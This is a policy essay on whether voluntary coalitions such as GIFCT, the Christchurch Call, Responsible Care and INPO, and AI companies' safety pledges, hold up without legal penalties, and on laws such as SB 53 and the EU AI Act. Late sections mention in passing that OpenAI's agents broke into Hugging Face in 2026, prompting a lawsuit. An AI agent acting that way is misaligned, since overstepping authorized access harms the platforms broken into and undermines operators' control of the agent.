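GIFCT gained seven members in 2025 and lost one, X, which had helped found it eight years earlier. Fink believes membership raises a company's standards, and the small companies that have joined are evidence for this. Bengio expects companies to skimp on safety unless someone forces them not to. His view better fits X and the most burdensome parts of the AI pledges.

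### Getting into GIFCT

To join GIFCT, a company has to ban terrorist activity in its public rules, handle users' reports and appeals, and publish transparency reports. It must also commit to human rights, take an interest in technical tools such as the database, and support civil society groups that challenge extremism. GIFCT reports that its staff helped six platforms make a public commitment to human rights in 2025 and three publish their first transparency report. These changes are modest, but they required some work from the companies.

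Streamable, the small site where millions of people watched the Buffalo video, joined in 2024. Membership made it eligible for the hashes and alerts, though it can't provide the weekend staff the site lacked when the video spread. No law appears to have required Streamable to join, so this is a good example of how a voluntary forum can help a willing but poorly equipped company.

TikTok's application to join GIFCT failed in 2023 after two board members abstained, according to Dave's investigation for WIRED. The board then consisted of Meta, Microsoft, X and YouTube, three of which compete with TikTok for viewers. Competition may not explain the abstentions, since TikTok's Chinese ownership had also made it a political problem in Washington. Whatever the reason, GIFCT did not admit one of the world's largest video platforms until 2025. If a few AI developers ran a similar body, they could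 also keep out a rival.

GIFCT also changed who prepares applicants for membership. Tech Against Terrorism used to mentor them, but the two organisations split, and GIFCT launched its own advisory programme in 2025. GIFCT also planned to take over the human rights reviews from BSR in 2026. Applicants may get faster and more consistent help this way. However, the organisation that decides whether a company meets the criteria now also depends on that company's dues, which gives it a reason to be lenient.

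### Who pays

Dave reported that for years the founders gave GIFCT millions of dollars while most members paid nothing. At the end of 2021, GIFCT began suggesting contributions based on a company's revenue, with a top level of more than $750,000, but members could ignore the suggestion. If each of the three founders on the board in 2024 gave just $750,000, together they supplied 70% of that year's income. Losing a contribution of that size from a fourth founder would have reduced GIFCT's funding substantially.

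GIFCT made dues compulsory in 2025, describing the change as more sustainable and equitable. Its annual reports for 2024 and 2025 give the following accounts.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions | $3,207,500 | $3,760,921 |
| Total spending | $3,305,731 | $3,239,223 |
| Support for members | $1,117,713 | $1,226,367 |
| Academic research network | $489,000 | $391,669 |
| Database and incident response | $183,753 | $215,588 |
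| Database and incident response as a share of total spending | 5.6% | 6.7% |

Contributions rose by 17%, and GIFCT went from a small deficit to a surplus of about $520,000. The 2025 figure includes money from outside the membership, and GIFCT doesn't break it down by company, so outsiders can't tell how much the dues raised or whether the founders still pay for most of the work. The dues don't seem to have deterred companies, since a record number joined in the year GIFCT introduced them.

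GIFCT spent very little on its two best-known tools, the hash database and incident response. It spent more on its academic network than on the two combined, and nearly six times as much on supporting members. However, its accounts exclude most of the cost of hash-sharing, because each member pays its own engineers to run the matching and its own reviewers to check the results. A company that paid its dues but cut its reviewers would still look like a member in good standing.

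### How X left

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and later renamed it X. The company lost its seat on GIFCT's board in 2024. The other founders chose to keep it as an ordinary member rather than try to expel it, even though GIFCT was worried about Hamas material on the site that summer.

There was a reasonable case for keeping X. An expelled company would stop contributing hashes and receiving alerts during an attack, so more footage might reach its users. But keeping X let the other members see how little happened to a company that fell out with the forum. X left anyway in 2025, according to GIFCT "to focus on its internal trust and safety efforts". That explains little, because the 39 remaining members presumably do such work while belonging to GIFCT. Dues became compulsory that year, but nothing GIFCT has published shows that money was the reason X left.

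GIFCT could not make X stay. It had cut off five non-member companies from the hash database in 2022, and X presumably lost its access too, but that penalty only works on a company that wants the hashes. The penalty also hurts the remaining members, who no longer receive X's hashes.

### The Christchurch Call after Ardern

The Christchurch Call has never charged its supporters, but it has struggled to keep governments interested. In April 2023, after leaving office, Ardern became New Zealand's special envoy for the Call. In this unpaid post she advised her Labour successor, Chris Hipkins, and then Christopher Luxon, whose National Party won that year's election. The Call continued after she left office, though it was so closely tied to her that it could easily have ended then.

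But Luxon's government stopped paying for the Call. *Joint Statement Of Christopher Luxon And Emmanuel Macron* announced in May 2024 that a new charity, the Christchurch Call Foundation, would take over the secretariat, and that New Zealand's taxpayer funding would end on 30 June. The Call then had 56 governments and 19 online service providers as supporters, up from twelve providers a few years earlier. Ardern's unpaid term as envoy also ended on 30 June, and she became the Call's patron, another unpaid role. Council on Foundations' *Right Honourable Dame Jacinda Ardern* still lists her as patron.

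The foundation has found money so far. New Zealand's Charities Register shows income of NZ$3.72 million and spending of NZ$2.25 million for the year to March 2025. Some of the income came from philanthropy. Carnegie Corporation's *The Christchurch Call Foundation* lists a twelve-month grant from the American foundation in December 2024 to help with the launch, and a two-year grant in March 2026 to expand the work. Philanthropic money could make the Call less dependent on the companies it is supposed to influence, but a charity then has to keep renewing grants to pay the staff behind a promise made by dozens of governments. New Zealand has not withdrawn entirely, since GIFCT's *Governance* lists it and France among the governments on the forum's advisory committee.

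Few supporters are publicly known to have left the Call, but that is weak evidence of commitment, because staying requires almost nothing of them. When OpenAI and Anthropic joined in November 2023, Axios noted that supporters had virtually no reporting requirements. A company could cut its moderation staff and still take credit for signing. Ardern told Axios that some firms were moderating less, which she linked to job cuts, and that they had often not used the crisis protocols properly in the weeks after Hamas attacked Israel. The Call's latest progress report covered only two companies, Google and Microsoft.

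### AI developers in both coalitions

Anthropic also joined GIFCT in 2025, the year X left. Membership of either body commits an AI developer to work against terrorist use of its products, but not to test its models for other dangers or to control its agents. The Call's promises were written with posts and livestreams in mind, and it isn't obvious how they apply to a private conversation with a chatbot.

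A mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026 exposed that gap. OpenAI had banned the attacker from ChatGPT without telling the authorities, and the Canadian government threatened to intervene, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* (2026). Windeler and Rice write in *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* that the company's safety team had recommended contacting the police. By then, OpenAI had supported the Christchurch Call for more than two years. None of the Call's promises clearly required OpenAI to report the attacker, so the case is better evidence that the pledge had fallen behind the technology than that OpenAI broke a promise.

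The Call's foundation has since turned to chatbots. In April 2026 it was in talks with ThroughLine, a New Zealand company that AI developers pay to direct users in crisis to helplines. ThroughLine wanted to build a similar tool, with guidance from the Call, for users who show signs of violent extremism. The tool would probably combine a specially trained chatbot with referrals to people. ThroughLine's founder, Elliot Taylor, had not set a release date or decided whether the tool might alert the authorities.

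The foundation is also building a test with Digital Public Square, a Canadian non-profit. Software simulates a user vulnerable to radicalisation and holds long conversations with different chatbots. Judges then score the replies against criteria that specialists in extremism helped to write. Windeler and Rice, who work for the two organisations, expected to publish results later in 2026. If the results identify the chatbots by name, they could put some pressure on the Call's AI members, which otherwise report on themselves.

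### What the 2023 signatories could show

The White House commitments of 2023 allow a broader check, because the same eight promises applied to sixteen companies. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company pays outsiders to report flaws. They searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 and gave a point wherever they found enough evidence. Two researchers independently scored all 480 answers and agreed on about three-quarters of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

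The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Among the other companies, Amazon and Meta each scored 67%, Nvidia scored 50%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored 13%.

| What the company promised to do | Companies with enough public evidence, of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 |
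| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Report inappropriate uses | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Take part in a forum that shares information about risks | 7 |
| Share information with governments | 2 |
| Test for every kind of risk the pledge names | 2 |
| Empower its trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect threats from insiders | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

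All sixteen companies took the steps that required little effort or helped to sell their products. Reporting on a model's abilities is close to advertising, and every company got its point for joining a forum by belonging to a large consortium run by a US government institute. Far fewer could show that they had shared any information about risks.

Model weight security had the lowest average score of the eight commitments, at 17%. Eleven companies scored zero, and the best three, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, satisfied two of the three points. Good security is expensive and customers rarely see it, so a company under pressure might be expected to cut spending here. But Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they found no public evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences to potential thieves. Some signatories also barely develop their own models, so they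 have few weights to protect.

The second-lowest result, an average of 34% for encouraging outsiders to report flaws, is harder to excuse. Half the companies scored zero. Reward schemes only work if people know about them, so companies are unlikely to be running them without disclosing it. More likely, they don't much want strangers looking for faults in their products, or hadn't thought it worth the money.

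The highest average score was 92%, for watermarking and related methods, but it overstates how well the companies did. Eight of the sixteen didn't make models that produce sound or pictures, and the researchers counted them as having kept the commitment anyway. The other eight averaged 84%, which is still the highest result for any commitment.

Only Google and Inflection got the point for empowering their trust and safety teams. The evidence was that those teams took part in decisions before a launch and had the authority to block malicious users. OpenAI had the highest overall score in the study but did not get this point. Its executives reportedly dismissed internal safety warnings before the break-ins of 2026.

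A high score doesn't show that the pledge changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the eight that joined that September averaged 45%, though both groups had had more than 15 months to publish evidence. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, against about 40% for the rest. The forum publishes guidance on meeting such commitments, but its members were also the largest developers and had the most staff. To separate the effect of a pledge from what a company would have done anyway, the researchers recommend that signatories report after six months on what they have changed.

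### The Seoul deadline

The Seoul commitments set the Paris summit in February 2025 as the deadline for publishing a safety framework, and at least nine of the sixteen original signatories met it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had theirs, and Naver's dates from 2024, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Wildeford, writing from Paris during the summit, listed new ones from Amazon, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. The cluster of announcements suggests that a public deadline makes companies act, even without a penalty. xAI's document was only a draft, though, and the company didn't replace it until August, about three months later than it had planned.

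Others missed the date by much more. Twenty companies had signed by then, and in November 2025 the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least twelve that had published or announced frameworks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that eight signatories still had none, including all three Chinese ones, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.ai. These companies remained signatories nine months after the summit despite missing the pledge's only deadline, so the list of signatories is a poor guide to who is taking part.

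Publishing a document is also the easiest thing the Seoul text asks for. The frameworks make it difficult to tell whether a company has kept the most demanding promise, to hold back a model that is too dangerous. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve of them on 65 criteria, comparing them with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores were low. The researchers say this may be natural in such a young field, but they found the wording too vague to predict what a company would decide, or to judge afterwards whether it had kept its commitments. Such wording lets a company avoid doing what it promised without visibly breaking the promise.

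### Promises that companies have loosened

Some companies have changed their promises openly. Google said in 2018, after protests by its employees, that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. Wildeford recounts that it removed that commitment in early 2025, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape. He thinks the change may have been justified, but sees it as part of a pattern in which companies make bold promises under public scrutiny and quietly retreat when their interests shift. Google had made this promise to the public on its own initiative, so dropping it didn't breach either of its pledges to governments.

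OpenAI and Anthropic loosened commitments that are closer to the Seoul text. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework allowing it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would announce any such change and keep its own protections stronger than the rival's. Anthropic had committed to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it dropped that unilateral commitment and began to distinguish what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It argued that the world might become less safe if careful developers stopped while others carried on.

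Both companies explained their changes publicly, as the Seoul commitments require, so neither change was a breach. Their argument has some merit, because a pause by one company could let a less careful one take the lead. But with these changes, two of the developers with the best scores for 2023 had made important protections depend on what their competitors did.

METR's reviews gave the public an outside judgement on some of Anthropic's safety claims in 2026. The public doesn't have even that for most other signatories.

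### Who did not sign the 2026 accord

Microsoft and Amazon are the most surprising absences from the 2026 accord, because both had signed the two earlier pledges. Wang and colleagues scored Microsoft above Meta and Nvidia, which both signed, and Amazon level with Meta, so their absence doesn't indicate a worse record. Microsoft has also funded GIFCT since its foundation, which shows that it will support a voluntary body for years. It may have had less reason to endorse a text that a competitor had drafted over a few days.

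The accord also leaves out every developer based abroad. Mistral in France, Cohere in Canada and Zhipu in China had all signed the Seoul commitments. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, which make some of China's leading models, signed neither those commitments nor the accord. An American company that delays a release to satisfy its auditor could therefore lose customers to Microsoft, Amazon and foreign developers, none of which has promised to hire an auditor under the accord.

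### Why the least willing members are hardest to hold

Wildeford describes the problem among AI companies as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by cutting corners, although all would do better if none did. Suppose each of six developers could delay a model by three months to fix a dangerous flaw. Each delay costs the developer $1 billion in sales but is worth $400 million to each of the six, because it makes a disaster less likely. If all six delay, each gains $2.4 billion and loses $1 billion in sales, for a net gain of $1.4 billion. A developer that delays alone gains only $400 million, for a net loss of $600 million. A developer that doesn't delay while the other five do gains $2 billion and loses no sales.

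The five companies that delayed would still be better off than if none had delayed. But they would have lost customers to a competitor, and would be less likely to delay the next time. OpenAI's clause about rivals and Anthropic's revised policy are responses to this problem. GIFCT's founders faced a milder version when they paid for a forum that most members used for free, so they made every member pay.

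Compulsory dues worked, at least at first, because GIFCT can withhold its database from nonmembers. AI developers can't limit the benefits of safety to members in the same way, since everyone gains when a careful company prevents a disaster, including competitors that have made no commitments.

Even GIFCT can't ask more of a member than membership is worth to that company. Shared hashes are more useful to a company with many moderators, because it has people to review the matches. A company that has cut its moderators therefore has less to lose by leaving, although its behaviour is what the other members most want to change. Strict companies may also lose some users. Free Malaysia Today cites a 2025 study by New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, which found that heavier moderation had driven sympathisers of militant groups to less regulated services such as Telegram.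 Few platforms would mind losing those users, but AI developers compete for customers they badly want to keep.

Reputation is supposed to make up for the missing penalties. Wildeford argues that a company that breaks a public commitment risks outrage and government action if people are paying attention. X left GIFCT with a note of thanks in an annual report. The 2026 accord has no dues, entry criteria or procedure for expelling anyone. If one of its six signatories missed the deadline to hire an auditor, the other five could complain publicly, but if that signatory were Nvidia, which sells chips to most of the industry, some of them would be criticising their supplier.

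## Whether pledges need law behind them

Critics of the Christchurch Call and the AI pledges expect companies to break their promises when keeping them becomes expensive, because breaking them carries no penalty. They also fear that such promises delay legislation. Two older industries, chemicals and nuclear power, made similar promises after disasters, and researchers have had decades to study the results. The laws that followed the Christchurch attack offer some evidence on whether voluntary promises delay legislation.

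### The chemical industry after Bhopal

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American public did not distinguish much between chemical companies, so careful firms suffered for the failures of others. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In October 1989 the industry's main trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme from Canada, and required all members to take part.

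Responsible Care included more than 100 management practices but didn't specify how much companies had to achieve. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving a figure, so a company could meet it by redesigning a factory or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member but had never done so when *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme worked.

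King and Lenox used the reports on toxic emissions that American factories must file with the government, covering 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They estimated how much each plant would be expected to emit given its size, its type of product and the year, and gave a worse score to plants that emitted more. They combined the plant scores for each firm and measured how the firm's score changed from year to year.

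Members did not improve faster than non-members, and in the simpler version of the analysis they improved more slowly. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, this gap was no longer statistically significant, so they were cautious about claiming that the programme did harm. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, but the faster progress after 1990 came from companies outside the programme, while members kept to roughly their earlier pace.

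Companies that polluted more than similar firms were more likely to be members. They had the most to learn from the others and the most to gain from looking responsible. This pattern may partly reflect more honest reporting, since a company that records its emissions carefully appears to pollute more than one that doesn't. King and Lenox acknowledged this possibility, and their models explained only a small part of the variation between firms.

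Later research on the same programme is more mixed. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) studied 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and found that members' plants released 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants of non-members. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), however, estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. With a different statistical method, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or roughly 15% if the starting rate was the same. The size of the benefit is very uncertain, but both methods suggest that membership reduced accidents.

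These results are compatible, because an explosion can destroy a company's own plant, kill its workers and make the news, whereas routine emissions mostly harm other people and attract little attention. A promise without penalties seems to work better when breaking it would also hurt the company. Developers are therefore probably less likely to keep the most expensive AI promises, such as withholding a finished model, because a developer that breaks them may profit for a long time before anything goes wrong.

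King and Lenox suggested another weakness. Fishermen who overfish reduce their own future catch, so they have a direct reason to restrain one another. Chemical companies were mainly protecting a shared reputation, which a trade association can improve without improving anyone's conduct. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical firm did less harm to other firms after the industry set up its new institution. Outsiders may have had good reason to trust the other firms more by then, or the programme may have protected companies from the consequences of accidents without making them much cleaner.

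Mandatory third-party certification, introduced in 2005, did not transform the programme either. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, compared 1,136 facilities before and after the change and found no statistically significant effect on accidents. Accidents are rare, so a modest benefit could be hard to detect. Still, the result should lower expectations of the auditors that the 2026 accord requires.

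### The nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated told the industry to set and police its own standards, alongside stricter government ones. That December the utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011) studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies, and its report details how the institute pressured its members.

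INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A team of about 20 people, many of them borrowed from other utilities, prepared for two weeks and then spent two weeks at the plant. The team graded the site from 1, the best, to 5. Every year INPO's president gathered the heads of the 26 utilities in a private room and told them all the grades. Anyone whose plant had received a 4 had to explain it to the others on the spot. A plant that received a 5 had to shut down, though no site had received one since the late 1980s.

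Good grades also lowered a plant's premiums at Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer the utilities jointly owned. A utility that left INPO had to show the insurer that it had arranged equally strict oversight, and none had ever tried. Because a nuclear plant's owner could hardly do without insurance, this penalty worked on reluctant members in a way that GIFCT's could not work on X.

The strongest pressure came from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. In 1984, INPO's inspectors began reporting serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including workers asleep on the job. The owner's response did not satisfy them, and INPO sent more inspectors and letters. The NRC eventually ordered the plant to shut down. When the owner submitted a plan to restart it, INPO convened an industry panel that condemned the plan, and several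 executives lost their jobs. INPO had no power to close the plant, but its criticism threatened the owner because the NRC had that power and paid attention to what INPO said.

The utilities accepted this treatment because they shared the consequences of any accident. According to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, they supported INPO because they recognised that the actions of one utility affected them all. This shared exposure also gave the industry a reason to keep its failures quiet. In an early example from Trout (2025), *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer. Embarrassing details about both companies began to come out, and they settled after other utilities pressed them to.

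Safety at American nuclear plants improved greatly. INPO's president told the oil spill commission that a typical reactor had once shut down automatically about seven times a year, and that the average had since fallen to zero. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reported that workers' routine exposure to radiation had dropped by a factor of six. INPO's contribution is hard to measure. Every utility with a nuclear plant joined, so nobody can compare members with non-members as King and Lenox did, and federal regulation became stricter over the same years.

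INPO's system also kept information from the public. Its reports went to members and their insurer, and NRC inspectors could read them but not take copies. *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (GAO, 1991) found no evidence that the NRC was relying on INPO instead of doing its own inspections. But even a successful industry body can displace some public oversight. The report describes about 12 cases in two years in which the NRC decided against issuing a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. The NRC had also cut back one type of special inspection in 1982 because INPO was doing similar work.

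Some of the conditions behind INPO's success are now weakening. According to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new kinds of reactor had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. Many of the nine are start-ups, and an adviser to one that had not joined said it was too early to commit fully to INPO's framework. The NRC also planned to inspect plants less often, which its chair justified partly by the industry's strong safety culture. Newcomers that have never been through a shared crisis may see membership mostly as a burden.

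### Which of these conditions GIFCT and AI developers have

The table compares the two older programmes with GIFCT and with the companies that signed the 2026 accord.

| | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s | GIFCT | AI developers under the accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who inspects members | Teams of staff and peers, every two years | Nobody; members assess themselves | Nobody; GIFCT checks policies when a company applies | An auditor that each company hires |
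| Financial cost of a bad result | Higher insurance premiums | None from the programme | None | None in the accord |
| Regulator behind the promises | One that can close a plant | One for pollution, but not for the programme's codes | Several abroad, but none enforces GIFCT's criteria | The EU and some states; no federal licence |
| Harm to others from one member's failure | Severe | Considerable | Moderate | Probably considerable |
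| Competition between members | Limited | Strong | Strong | Intense |

GIFCT resembles Responsible Care much more than it resembles INPO. It has never sent a team to check how members handle hash matches, and it has far less money for such work. INPO's 2010 budget was $99 million, about 30 times what GIFCT spent in 2025. GIFCT's members face some risk from one another's failures, since the public and governments blamed the large platforms together after Christchurch. But a platform can survive another platform's scandal much more easily than a nuclear utility could survive a second Three Mile Island.

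AI developers are more exposed to one another's failures. Trout argues that an "AI Three Mile Island" could devastate the whole industry, and that business customers find it hard to judge which company's models are safe. The break-ins of 2026 partly support him, because Washington responded with one accord for the leading companies rather than separate measures against those responsible. But AI developers can also gain from a competitor's accident. A business that loses confidence in one AI model can switch to another within days, whereas a nuclear utility in the 1980s had little chance of winning customers from the owner of Peach Bottom.

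Insurance is even further from the nuclear model. Trout notes that specialist start-ups and a few established insurers have begun to cover AI, but only against small and medium-sized accidents. EconoFact, a website that explains economic policy, cites a 2025 report that OpenAI could not buy enough cover for the lawsuits it might face. Some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money instead, which would leave them without an outside insurer that might demand better safeguards.

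An insurer alone may not be enough, because the owner of Three Mile Island already had liability insurance before the accident. Trout thinks an industry-owned insurer works better, since its owners have a direct interest in one another's behaviour. He had earlier proposed in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) that the law require AI developers to insure against catastrophes, which would copy one of INPO's advantages but depend on legislation.

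The evidence doesn't support the broad claim that pledges fail without penalties. Responsible Care seems to have reduced accidents without serious sanctions, and INPO never had the power to fine anyone. But INPO could find out which members were performing badly and make sure they faced consequences from their peers, their insurer and ultimately the regulator. The 2026 accord may identify poor performers if the auditors are good, but it doesn't provide for any consequences.

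### The laws that followed Christchurch

Australia legislated before the Call existed. On 4 April 2019, less than three weeks after the attack, its parliament passed a law against sharing "abhorrent violent material", which includes footage of a murder or terrorist act recorded by the perpetrator or an accomplice. A company that does not remove such footage "expeditiously" can be fined up to 10% of its annual turnover. The bill went through both houses in two days. Australia also signed the Call, which came six weeks later and so cannot have slowed or shaped this law.

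The European Union had started even earlier, in March 2018, when the European Commission recommended that companies remove terrorist content within an hour of an official report. Six months later it proposed to make the deadline compulsory. The regulation passed in April 2021 and has applied since June 2022. It lets an authority in one member state order a company anywhere in the EU to take material down across the whole union within an hour. Companies that persistently fail to comply can be fined up to 4% of worldwide turnover. They must also keep the removed material for six months in case of an appeal or an investigation. A similar retention rule would make GIFCT's hashes easier to check.

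Britain published its plans for an online safety law on 8 April 2019, after about two years of preparation and five weeks before the Paris summit. The Online Safety Act passed in October 2023, and its duties on illegal content took effect in March 2025. Companies must assess the risk that people will use their services to spread terrorist content and take proportionate steps against it. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

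These dates strongly suggest that the Call did not prevent legislation in the countries that signed it. Governments continued with laws they had already planned, and France and New Zealand, which led the Call, passed laws of their own. France passed a law in 2020 imposing a one-hour deadline, which its constitutional court struck down. New Zealand passed a narrower law in 2021 that lets officials order the removal of illegal material. According to Howell, the Call's commitments for governments included developing and applying laws.

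The Call may have slowed some of this legislation. The EU took two and a half years to pass its regulation and Britain took four and a half to pass its act, but both had other reasons for delay. The European Parliament fought over whether companies should have to filter uploads, and Britain had four prime ministers between the first plans and the final act. A government that wanted to wait could have cited the Call as a reason, but the main disputes were about free speech and the burden on small companies.

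The best evidence that voluntary pledges delay legislation comes from the United States before Christchurch. The bill that companies hoped to prevent with their hash database in 2016 never became law. Its opponents had other objections, such as privacy, so the database may not have been decisive. The United States still has no equivalent of the European or British laws, and the First Amendment would make one difficult to write.

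Other industries show more clearly the harm delay can do. American power companies opposed regulation of toxic coal ash and adopted a voluntary plan instead, and the federal environmental agency stepped back from regulating it. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash, the oil spill commission reported. In 2004 the main regulator of American financial markets let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Its chairman called the programme "fundamentally flawed" when he ended it in 2008. Both agencies relied on companies' promises instead of supervising them, unlike European governments after Christchurch.

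The coalition probably influenced how regulators apply the newer laws. In June 2025 Ofcom, which enforces the Online Safety Act, proposed that some services should prepare a crisis plan and use hash-matching to detect terrorist content. GIFCT, which Ofcom had consulted about the Buffalo shooting, had spent years developing both practices. Regulators can therefore learn from a voluntary tool what is technically possible. Such a tool can also become compulsory in practice, as Radsch predicted. However, Ofcom's proposal is public and open to challenge, unlike the private pressure that rights groups feared most.

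### How AI promises became legal duties

Governments have already turned the main promise made in Seoul, to publish a safety framework, into law. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. If they change it significantly, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, takes a similar approach. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks, and a code of practice explains how they can use a framework to do this. All three laws also cover incident reporting.

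| | Seoul commitments | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | May 2024 | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Who is covered | 20 companies that chose to sign | Developers of very large models with revenue above $500 million | Similar to SB 53 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models in the EU |
| Central duty | Publish a framework | Publish a framework and follow it | Publish a framework and follow it | Assess and reduce severe risks |
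| Maximum penalty | None | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The laws would have mattered for the Seoul signatories that missed their deadline without penalty. California's attorney general could sue a company covered by SB 53 that published no framework. The law also forbids materially false statements about whether a company is following its framework, and a voluntary pledge can do little about such statements.

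However, SB 53 lets each company set its own thresholds and decide what counts as enough protection, so a weak framework can stay weak. Stelling and colleagues found existing frameworks vague, and it is hard to show that a company has broken a vague promise, even a legally binding one. SB 53 could even encourage vagueness, since precise commitments give the attorney general a clearer case. The fines are also small, since $1 million is only 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, the least the law covers.

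Pledges influenced these laws. The safety framework began as a company policy and became an international commitment in Seoul, which made it a familiar idea that lawmakers could adopt. Wildeford compares this to aviation, where airlines adopted technical standards through their associations before the government made them mandatory. But several leading developers opposed SB 1047, the earlier California bill that Bengio defended, although it would have required little more than they had already promised. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

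Basing a law on voluntary pledges can also weaken it, because lawmakers who start from what companies already accept may find it difficult to go further. New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act with fines of up to $30 million and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of severe harm. After negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul, the final version was much closer to California's law.

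Meta's record shows that companies treat vague promises differently from precise ones. It signed the 2023 and 2024 commitments and the 2026 accord, but in 2025 it refused to sign the EU's code of practice, citing legal uncertainty. The code is also voluntary, but it is much more detailed, and a regulator can use it to judge whether a company is obeying the AI Act. Meta is still bound by the act, so it has to show that it complies in some other way.

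### The accord and federal legislation

The United States has no federal law like SB 53. Duball calls the 2026 accord a stopgap for federal legislation, which President Trump opposes and over which Congress is deadlocked. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that advances in the technology had "rendered obsolete" the recommendations of an earlier congressional task force on AI. The deadlock predates the accord, but the accord may help prolong it, because members of Congress who oppose a law can now point to an alternative that the president has signed.

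The accord briefly mentions future laws, which Basu reads as keeping open the possibility of a tougher federal system. Congress could legislate with or without the accord, so the mention is more useful as evidence of what the companies were willing to say in public. If one of the six later opposed a bill requiring independent audits, critics could point out that its chief executive had signed a statement that such a law might make sense.

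The greater danger to existing laws comes from attempts to override the states. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to bar states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, but a judge or Congress can. If Congress overrode SB 53 and the RAISE Act without replacing them, American developers' legal duty to follow a safety framework would end, apart from what the EU requires. A pledge would then have taken the place of a law, and the accord would not restore that duty, because it does not mention frameworks or thresholds.

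Courts may act before Congress does. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, a legal advocacy group and a law firm filed a class action against OpenAI in California. According to Duball, they allege that the break-in violated the state's computer fraud law, and they cite SB 53 to argue that the agents' autonomy does not excuse OpenAI. Alex Pascal, who favours ordinary regulation of AI, told NPR that the only way to reduce the harm includes robust legal liability. A lawsuit can impose a cost that the accord does not, but only after the harm has happened and usually after years of litigation.

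### The advantages of a voluntary promise

Supporters of pledges reply that companies can change voluntary terms much faster than a legislature can amend a statute. GIFCT's members agreed to share hashes of the Christchurch video within 48 hours, although it fell outside their rules. SB 53, by contrast, covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computation, the law won't cover those models until the legislature amends it, although a state agency must recommend updates every year.

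Being able to change pledges quickly is less useful if companies do so to loosen them, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with parts of theirs. A law can also be flexible where it needs to be. SB 53 lets a company rewrite its framework as often as it likes if it explains the changes, and the EU can revise its code of practice without amending the AI Act. Parliaments can also act quickly after a crisis. Australia's passed its 2019 law in two days, though that left little time to consider what the law meant by "expeditiously".

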